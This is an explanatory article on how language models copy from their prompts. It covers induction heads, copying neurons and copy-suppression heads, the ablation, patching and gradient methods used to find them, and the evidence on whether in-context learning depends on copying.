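# Copying neurons and induction heads in in-context learning, and how attribution methods find them

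## What happens inside a language model when it learns from examples in its prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a user who wants to classify film reviews can paste in a few labelled reviews, add an unlabelled one, and let the model continue the text. Each labelled review is called a demonstration, and a prompt with n demonstrations is an n-shot prompt. In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have since tried to work out which parts of a model produce it.

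Some of that research concerns a failure in which a model sometimes repeats an answer from a demonstration when it should have worked out a new one. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) traces such errors to a small set of "copying neurons" and reports that removing them improved the model's answers on other tasks. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what a neuron is, how it differs from the attention heads that carry information between parts of a prompt, and what sort of experiment can show that either one causes an error.

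Ali and colleagues illustrate the problem with this 2-shot prompt:

> Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →

The rule, which the prompt never states, is to count vowels. "Octopus" has three, so the right continuation is "3".

In-context learning also has a broader meaning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as the fall in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This measure includes every benefit of having more preceding text, whether or not the text contains a task. The vowel prompt is in-context learning in the narrower, few-shot sense.

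### From text to a probability

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens*, a paper presenting a browser tool for looking inside models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). For simplicity, we treat every word, digit and arrow in the vowel prompt as one token. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each vector is a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model.

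The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position, the arrow after "Octopus", so that is the position to follow. At the start, this vector represents an arrow and little else. It contains no information about octopuses, vowels or digits, so as the model runs, it must add whatever information the answer depends on.

It arrives in layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, made up of neurons. Both blocks compute something from the current vector and add the result back to it. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. By the end, the vector is a plain sum of everything that went in:

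$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the sum runs over the layers $\ell$. The model then multiplies $h_{\text{final}}$ by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

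Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to split the score of a predicted token into one direct contribution per component. This gives a number for how much a given head added to the score of "2". However, the simple sum leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at several points in the model. A component also changes what later components compute, and the sum counts this indirect effect as part of the later components' contributions.

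### What heads and neurons do

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It has two jobs, and a separate set of weights for each. The first is choosing where to look. The head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Where query and key match well, the attention weight is high:

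$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left( \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right)$$

The constant $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The second job is deciding what to bring back. The head computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position, takes the average of these under the weights $a_{ij}$, and passes it through an output matrix $W_O$ into the current residual stream:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

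The condition $j \le i$ means that information only flows forwards. The vector at the last arrow can include information from the whole prompt, but the vector at the first "2" contains no information about "Octopus".

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable. In the vowel prompt, two heads could attend from the last arrow to the "2" and the "5" with identical attention patterns, but one could bring back which digits they are while the other brings back only the fact that they are digits. The first head would make the model more likely to repeat one of those answers, while the second would only make it more likely to answer with a digit.

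A neuron works on one position at a time. It compares the residual stream $x$ with an input direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$ to get a single number, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed output direction to the stream:

$$n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{contribution} = n\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The input direction determines which patterns activate the neuron, and the output direction determines which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. For example, if $w_{\text{out}}$ lines up with the unembedding direction for "2", a large activation makes "2" more likely. Llama 3 and some other models use gated neurons, which multiply the activation by a second value read from the stream, but the neuron's contribution is still a number times a fixed direction.

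A neuron at the last arrow can therefore respond to the "2" in the prompt only through information that attention heads have already moved to the arrow's position. If copying neurons exist there, they act on the output of heads that fetch the labels, so the two have to be understood together.

Models also have many neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a 32-layer model with a 4,000-dimensional stream would have about half a million. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A neuron that promotes copying may well do other things too.

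### How to tell which component is responsible

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model wrongly repeats a label. This correlation doesn't show that the neuron is part of a copying mechanism. The neuron might respond to rare words, and the model might do badly on rare words for some other reason. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, observes that a representation can track a property that the model never uses. Researchers can only tell whether the model uses the property by changing the representation and watching the output.

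The same gap appears in work on refusals. An observer can decode refusal from a layer if some of its activations correlate with the model refusing a request, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that this doesn't justify saying the layer computes refusal. The gap can also affect scores for single units. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scores units inside attention heads in two ways. One score sorts a unit's activation into eight bins and measures how much the bin reveals about the type of prompt. The other measures how much the log-probability of the right answer drops when the unit is set to zero. The first score doesn't use the model's output, so the two can rank units differently.

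Setting a component to zero is the simplest form of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The measured effect is

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the component replaced})$$

where $M$ is some number read from the output, such as the probability of "2". Zero is an arbitrary replacement, since an activation of zero has no special meaning to the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the component's average over a dataset slightly more principled. Either way, ablation is blunt. It removes everything the component was doing, so a changed answer shows that the component mattered without showing which part of its work mattered.

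Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a similar destination prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved value. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts "Rome" for a destination prompt about the Colosseum's city. When they take the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and insert it at the same layer, the model predicts "Paris" instead. Since the prompts differ in little besides the landmark, the inserted state must carry information about the landmark.

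One could do the same with the vowel prompt, starting from a run in which the model wrongly answers "2". One would make a second prompt with the first label changed to "7", record what one attention head adds at the last arrow there, and insert it into the first run. If "7" becomes more likely and "2" less likely, the head was carrying the identity of the label.

Patching an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can fetch the "2" without the other, disabling one of them changes nothing, so testing the necessity of one head at a time misses both. Something close to this happens in real models, where backup heads become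 active after an experimenter removes the head that normally performs the task. In one measurement they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

Testing each of half a million neurons in a separate run takes a lot of compute. Computing gradients takes less, because one backward pass through the model yields the gradient for every component. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if an activation rose by a tiny amount. Multiplying it by the change that ablation or patching would make to the activation gives an estimate of the effect on the output.

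Gradient times activation assumes that the output changes linearly with the neuron's activation, which is sometimes far from true. Suppose that a model is choosing only between "2" and "3", that "2" leads by 6 logits, and that a single neuron supplies the entire lead. Removing the neuron would lower the probability of "2" from about 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve from logits to probabilities is almost flat near 0.998, so gradient times activation attributes a change of only about 0.015 to the neuron. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called gradient saturation, as one of the reasons for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path instead of taking just one. Ali and colleagues base their search for copying neurons on Integrated Gradients.

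### The rule and the answers

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. In their experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave non-trivial performance, even when the demonstrations had incorrect labels. Task learning improved with larger models and more demonstrations, while recognition did not.

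Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) use the terms more narrowly in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They define recognition as identifying the set of possible labels and learning as finding out which label goes with which input, and they attribute the two largely to different attention heads. They describe the recognition heads as overlapping heavily with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. In their account, the recognition heads push the vector at the last position towards the labels in general, and the task-learning heads then turn it towards the correct one.

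This division of labour is harmless for film reviews, because one of the two labels in the prompt, "positive" or "negative", is always correct. In the vowel prompt, the correct answer, "3", is not among the labels. Strongly favouring "2" and "5" in particular can only hurt, although favouring digits in general would also make "3" more likely.

A toy calculation shows how close the contest can be. The logits below are invented, and only three tokens compete.

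| Contribution at the last arrow | "2" | "5" | "3" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads that bring back the labels | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Components that carry the vowel count of "Octopus" | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |

Softmax gives "3" a probability of 55% and "2" a probability of 33%, so the model answers correctly. Adding a neuron that responds to the fetched labels and raises the logits of "2" and "5" by one each increases the probability of "2" to 51% and lowers that of "3" to 31%, so the model repeats the label from "Dolphin". If the second label had contributed somewhat more, the model would have answered "5". Ali and colleagues propose that a small number of neurons change the answer in this way, and that zeroing them lets the model follow the rule.

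A "2" in the output does not prove that the model copied, though. "Dolphin" and "Octopus" both have seven letters, and both are sea animals. A model that took the numbers to depend on word length, or on the kind of thing named, would also answer "2" by applying a rule, though not the intended one. Two demonstrations are too few to rule out such readings. For this reason, *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which treats demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task, checks whether its examples identify a single concept. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that misreading the pattern can produce the same errors as copying. A "5" is harder to explain as a misreading, since "Octopus" has little in common with "Beautiful", but the model could still have miscounted.

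## How do attention heads copy text from the prompt?

The best-understood copying mechanism in language models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, it makes B more likely to come next. For example, if each word is one token, the circuit raises the probability of "Ruiz" after "Tomas Ruiz arrived. Tomas". One earlier occurrence of the name is enough, even if it never appeared in the training data.

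To do this, the model has to move information from position 2, which holds "Ruiz", to position 5, which holds the second "Tomas". Picking out position 2 is hard because its vector starts out representing "Ruiz" and contains nothing about "Tomas". A previous-token head in an early layer solves this by attending from each position to the one just before it and adding a record of the earlier token to the later position's vector.

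| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does it match "Tomas"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tomas | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | Ruiz | "Tomas" came before | yes |
| 3 | arrived | "Ruiz" came before | no |
| 4 | . | "arrived" came before | no |
| 5 | Tomas | "." came before | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5 its query represents "Tomas", and its keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to. Only the key at position 2 matches, so most of the attention goes there. The head then reads the token at position 2, "Ruiz", and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues point out that the identity of the attended token hardly affects where the head attends, although it determines what the head outputs.

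The same thing in symbols: let $e(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $W_{\text{prev}}$ be the matrix through which the previous-token head copies a token into the next position. Leaving out layer normalisation, positional information and some smaller terms, the induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} \approx e(t_i)\, W_Q W_K^\top\, e(t_j)^\top + e(t_i)\, W_Q W_K^\top W_{\text{prev}}^\top\, e(t_{j-1})^\top$$

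The first term compares the current token with the token at $j$, and the second compares the current token with the token before $j$. An induction head's weights make the second term large when the tokens it compares are the same. Softmax then amplifies the differences between scores. In a context of 50 tokens where every other score is zero, a matching position with a score of 5 gets 75% of the attention, and one with a score of 10 gets 99.8%.

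### Why it takes two layers

The second term exists only because a later head's key depends on an earlier head's output. This dependence is called K-composition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from Q-composition, where the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and V-composition, where it changes the later head's value.

In a model with one layer of attention, no earlier head exists and only the first term remains. A head's score for "Ruiz" would be the same whether "Tomas" or "Anna" stood before it. The head could still learn to attend from "Tomas" to "Ruiz", or the reverse, if the two often occurred together in the training data. It can't apply the rule to an arbitrary pair, because B and the second A initially share no information, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

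One can also build the missing term into the architecture. Olsson and colleagues trained models in which every key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The keys now contain information about the previous token, so a head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply it. This change affected whether and when induction heads formed in one- and two-layer models, as the account above predicts.

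Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, described a test of how well this account fits the heads that two-layer models without MLPs actually learn. He and his colleagues replaced a head's learned attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to prediction survived. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back preserved 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact A B … A matches, or to the first token, preserved about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row (A B C … A B) preserved another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained by exact matching.

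The evidence from larger models is less clear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablating eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three pretrained models, then measuring how often the model correctly continued a synthetic repeated sequence. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, while ablating random heads did not lower it. In OLMoE 1B-7B, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but ablating random heads also lowered it, to 1.30%. These results are consistent with the two-head account, but the intact models were right less than 5% of the time, so accuracy had little room to fall.

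Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second matching method in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "Tomas" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends to "Ruiz". This method uses Q-composition and needs no previous-token head.

The two heads sometimes work with MLPs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces an induction circuit in a small transformer that has learned to estimate, from its context, how often each state follows the current one. The second attention layer's queries and keys both read from the output of the first MLP layer, so neurons take part in the matching. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes heads that attend to the next token, alongside the usual previous-token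 heads, in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides.

### Scoring a head

Working out a circuit from the weights is feasible in very small models but much harder in large ones with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that is repeated once. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to a word only for being a plausible continuation based on training data statistics.

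For prefix matching, suppose the repeated block has $n$ tokens. The token at position $t$ in the second copy also stood at position $t-n$, and its old successor is at $t-n+1$. The score is the average attention weight on those successors:

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} a_{t,\,t-n+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long context scores close to 0. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a recent version of this test, with blocks of 60 random tokens after a start token.

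Raw attention weights can be misleading because, when there is nothing to retrieve, many heads attend mostly to the start token, whose value vector is small. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescaling the results to sum to one.

The copying score measures how far the head's output favours the attended token. The contribution from attending to one position $j$ is

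$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \left( u_{t_j} - \bar{u} \right)$$

where $u_{t_j}$ is the unembedding vector of the token at $j$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any increase that applies to all tokens equally, because softmax ignores it. A positive value means that the head makes the attended token more likely, and a negative value means that it makes it less likely. A copying score summarises such contributions over the test sequences. Olsson and colleagues average each of their scores over ten examples.

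This calculation covers only the head's direct effect on the output. Feucht and colleagues measure the whole effect with activation patching. Their prompt contains a sequence of random tokens, then another random token $r_1$, then the same sequence again, so $r_1$ should come next. They make a corrupted copy with different tokens in the first half, which leaves nothing to copy. They then take one head's output at the last position of the intact prompt and insert it while the model processes the corrupted prompt. The head's token copying score is the average rise in the probability of $r_1$. In Llama-2-7b, this score correlated at 0.63 with the attention-based score for prefix matching.

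Prefix matching and copying are clearly but far from perfectly related. Where a head attends and what information it moves from there are computed separately, so a model can learn prefix matching without copying, or the reverse. Olsson and colleagues found that transformers have many copying heads, only some of which are induction heads. For example, a head that always attends to the most recent name and makes the model more likely to predict it would score well on copying and badly on prefix matching.

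Conversely, a head may attend to exactly the right token but write something that later layers have to process before it affects the output, so its direct effect on that token's logit is small. Some heads even lower that logit. A low score can also be an artefact of the test. Olsson and colleagues accidentally left out the start token when they measured copying, and note that some heads that match prefixes on real text would get anomalously low scores as a result.

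Heads with high prefix-matching scores in the models studied also tended to have positive copying scores, and the association was strongest among the highest scorers. In small models without MLPs, both scores also agreed well with measures computed directly from the weights. Because the scores form a continuum, the number of heads counted as induction heads depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

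### How the circuit forms

An induction head is useless until a previous-token head forms in another layer, and the previous-token head can't copy text on its own. It is therefore not obvious why training would produce both. Two recent studies examine how the pair forms in models simple enough to follow closely.

Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Its input was a list of items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model had to produce that item's label. After training, the weights had a simple structure in which a single pattern dominated each layer's attention. In the first layer, each position attended to the previous one, so each label's position retrieved the item before it. In the second, the repeated item attended to the label whose position had retrieved a matching item.

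They then simplified the model further to analyse its training mathematically. The simplified model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the size of the vectors, but 19 numbers are enough to describe them at any point in training under three assumptions: all weights start at zero, each training step uses the average over all possible data, and no direction in the vector space is special. The proof rotates the data. Rotation leaves the data's distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same, and only a few patterns of weights meet that condition.

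Three of the 19 numbers became large, and each corresponds to a part of the circuit. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the label with a matching item, and the third makes the model output that label. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, training went almost the same way but slightly faster, so the circuit can form without changes to the other 16. The researchers also proved that the three numbers always emerge in a particular order, and that the time until the circuit appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context would make the model take about four times as long to learn the rule.

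In this task a copied label is always correct, because the query item is always in the list. The task is therefore good for studying how copying arises, but training on it does not reward any other strategy. The simplified model also concatenates the outputs of its layers instead of adding them, so they cannot interfere with each other as they can in a real residual stream.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, replaced tokens with random vectors. The model sees $T$ independent vectors followed by a query vector $e$, which is a noisy transformation of one of them, at a randomly chosen position $t_0$. The target depends on the vector that came next:

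$$e = C\, e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W\, e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

The matrices $C$ and $W$ stay fixed throughout, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The vectors are new each time, so the model can't memorise which one follows which. The query is never an exact copy of the vector it has to match, so the model can only use a correlation to find that vector.

When standard transformers learned the task, their loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and then went flat again. The scores for previous-token attention and induction rose from near chance to near 1 at the same moment as the drop, and the previous-token head was always in the earlier layer. Gonon and colleagues tried models of 2 to 32 layers, contexts of up to 1,024 vectors and various training settings. Models failed to learn the task under some combinations of these, but every model that solved it had high scores for both heads.

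They also tested whether the heads depend on the kind of data. They froze the trained attention layers, attached new input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, which suggests that the frozen heads match and copy in a way that isn't specific to one kind of data. State-space models and other architectures without attention did substantially worse on the original task with similar resources.

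Gonon and colleagues designed the task to rule out shortcuts, so it is unsurprising that successful models all learned the same circuit. They note that in other synthetic tasks, a model can memorise a fixed set of possible matches or recognise the matching token by some other feature. Natural text also offers many such shortcuts. The experiments show that ordinary training can easily produce the circuit, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on it.

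### Similar tokens and whole words

The circuit does not require an exact match. If similar words have similar vectors, the same query and key weights will also give a fairly high score to a word that resembles the current one. The pattern then becomes A* B* … A → B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B.

Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave this way in their larger models, including one that attends to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. They tested another, in layer 26 of a 40-layer model, on text resembling a few-shot prompt. Each line had two words that followed one of four templates, then a colon and the template's number. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the number after "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to the number after "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different template.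 Across similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to numbers from lines with the correct template. The head also passes the test on repeated random tokens, so it meets the strict definition of an induction head. However, it is a single head chosen as an illustration, and Olsson and colleagues could not work out from its weights how it recognises the templates.

Translation is also difficult because a word and its translation can have different numbers of tokens, so a head that copies one token at a time would lose track of which token to copy next. Feucht and colleagues argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. They looked for heads that promote a token at least two tokens ahead. For example, Llama splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before the word makes "ax" more likely to come two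 tokens later, the head probably carries information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues used the same patching method as before to search four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b) for concept heads. The best concept heads overlapped little with the best token-copying heads. Token heads attended to the token about to come next, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of a word, where earlier research found that models store information about the whole word. When the researchers repeated the search with random tokens in place of words, the largest effects fell to a third of their size or less, so concept heads are not just copying several tokens at once.

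Next they ablated the top heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. The test prompts listed ten words followed by a parallel list, which might contain translations, synonyms, antonyms or the same words again. Another version used random tokens. Llama-2-7b gave these results:

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy drops | model still succeeds |
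| Copying random tokens | little effect | model fails |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

The last row shows that English words can be copied by either route, and that removing one route leaves the other intact. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation between the routes was generally weaker for single-token words.

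After 32 token heads were ablated, the models began to paraphrase text they had previously copied exactly. When given a sentence by Nabokov to repeat, Llama-2-7b changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and dropped a phrase, but kept the meaning. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a list comprehension. These are chosen examples, and Feucht and colleagues picked 32 because it showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether. Still, the examples fit the accuracy results well, since the models had lost much of their ability to reproduce exact wording but could still carry over the content.

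To test what the concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run where the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had changed which word it translated without changing the output language.

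Deleting the token heads may therefore not stop a model from repeating a label by mistake. If the label is an ordinary word, such as the name of a city, concept heads can still reproduce it. With a digit, it is harder to tell whether token heads or concept heads did the copying, because a single token is both the exact text and the whole word.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

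The head's query depends on what the model is about to predict. If earlier layers have moved the residual stream towards the unembedding vector for "love", the query at that position matches the key of any earlier "love". The head's output then lowers the logit of the attended token. So the head suppresses a token only when the model is already predicting it and the token has appeared earlier in the context.

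McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the model's weights. They first calculated what L10H7 adds to the logits when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. They then built a query from each token's unembedding vector, as though the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. In 95.72% of cases, the same token's key scored highest. The match was much weaker when they built the queries from ordinary token representations instead. This suggests that the head wasn't merely matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

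Weights alone don't show what a head does on real text, so they also removed everything from L10H7's behaviour except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and of its output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token. Then they compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence $D$, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

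$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure rose to 88.1%. This evidence is unusually thorough for a single component because it covers ordinary web text, not just a task designed to bring out the behaviour. However, it concerns one head in a small model from 2019, and McDougall and colleagues do not explain precisely when or how strongly the head becomes active.

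McDougall and colleagues also use copy suppression to explain the "anti-induction heads" that Olsson and colleagues had found, which attend to the token that induction would predict and then lower its logit. On repeated random tokens, earlier induction heads have already made B likely, so a suppression head attends to B and lowers its logit. The head therefore gets a high prefix-matching score and a negative copying score, without needing a previous-token head of its own.

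Suppression heads also complicate ablation. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "2", which causes a suppression head to subtract 1. Ablating the copying head removes the 3 but also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary hands something to someone, cut off before the recipient's name. Three heads copy the correct name, "John", to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, later heads made up for part of the loss, and two suppression heads accounted for 39% of that compensation. An ablation can therefore understate a copying head's importance even when no backup head takes over.

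### Induction on the vowel prompt

In "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the current token is the last arrow. An arrow has occurred twice before, followed once by "2" and once by "5". The previous-token head has recorded "an arrow came before" at both digits, so an induction head that matches exactly one token gives them the same score, splits its attention about equally between them, and raises the logits of both. The invented figures in the first section, where the heads that bring back labels added 3 to both "2" and "5", describe this situation.

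The match doesn't depend on "octopus", so any other word before the last arrow would give the same result. An exact one-token induction head therefore can't identify the appropriate label, or detect that none is appropriate. With more demonstrations, its attention would divide among the labels roughly in proportion to how often each appeared, so its output would be biased towards the most common one.

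A head that matches two tokens does take the word into account. If the prompt had ended with "Dolphin →" again, the head would find the earlier "Dolphin →" and correctly promote "2". But "Octopus →" has not occurred before, so an exact match on two tokens finds nothing. A fuzzy match would probably find "Dolphin →", since both are sea animals, and promote "2" over "5". That would help if the task were to sort words by kind, but the number of vowels in "Dolphin" doesn't help predict the number in "Octopus".

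## Does in-context learning depend on copying?

An exact induction head can't solve the vowel prompt, but in-context learning as a whole might still depend on heads of this kind. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including those that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later experiments are mostly evidence against the hypothesis for few-shot tasks, although models do rely on copying in some tasks that look like rule learning.

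### The jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters over the course of training. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at two points in a text. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later named this measure the token-loss difference:

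$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the difference $L_{50} - L_{500}$ rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

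Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, didn't go through it.

The change also showed up in individual predictions, in ways an induction head would produce. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

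This evidence is correlational. Something else that forms in the same window could be responsible, and Olsson and colleagues consider other combinations of heads the most plausible alternative, since larger models can contain many more of them. They also say their argument is stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training, because a model could later replace one mechanism with another while the token-loss difference stayed at 0.4.

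The second piece of evidence comes from the models whose keys also contain information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This intervention suggests that being able to match on the previous token is enough to produce the jump in in-context learning in small models, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger ones.

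The third is ablation, which tests whether heads are necessary for in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head while keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads.

Oddly, removing most of the other heads increased the difference. Suppose that ablating a head damages the model's general knowledge and raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.4. At token 500 the model can partly make up for the damage by using the context, so the loss there rises only from 2.6 to 2.8. The token-loss difference goes from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the model has become worse at both positions. (These figures are invented.)

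It is also hard to estimate from such ablations what share of in-context learning the removed heads account for. Olsson and colleagues point out that the effect of removing several heads isn't the sum of their separate effects.

They ran no ablations on their larger models. The cost of testing every head grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large costs about 21 times as much to test. Their own grading of the evidence reflects the gap:

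| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

### Lower loss and few-shot accuracy

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues explain that large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text. That advantage is present at both token 50 and token 500, so subtracting one loss from the other removes it. In few-shot learning, by contrast, Pan and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning new mappings from demonstrations.

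Copying alone can also raise the token-loss difference. A news article repeats names and phrases, so a model that copies them will have a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50. Both positions come after the end of a 10-shot prompt made of single-token words, arrows, labels and commas.

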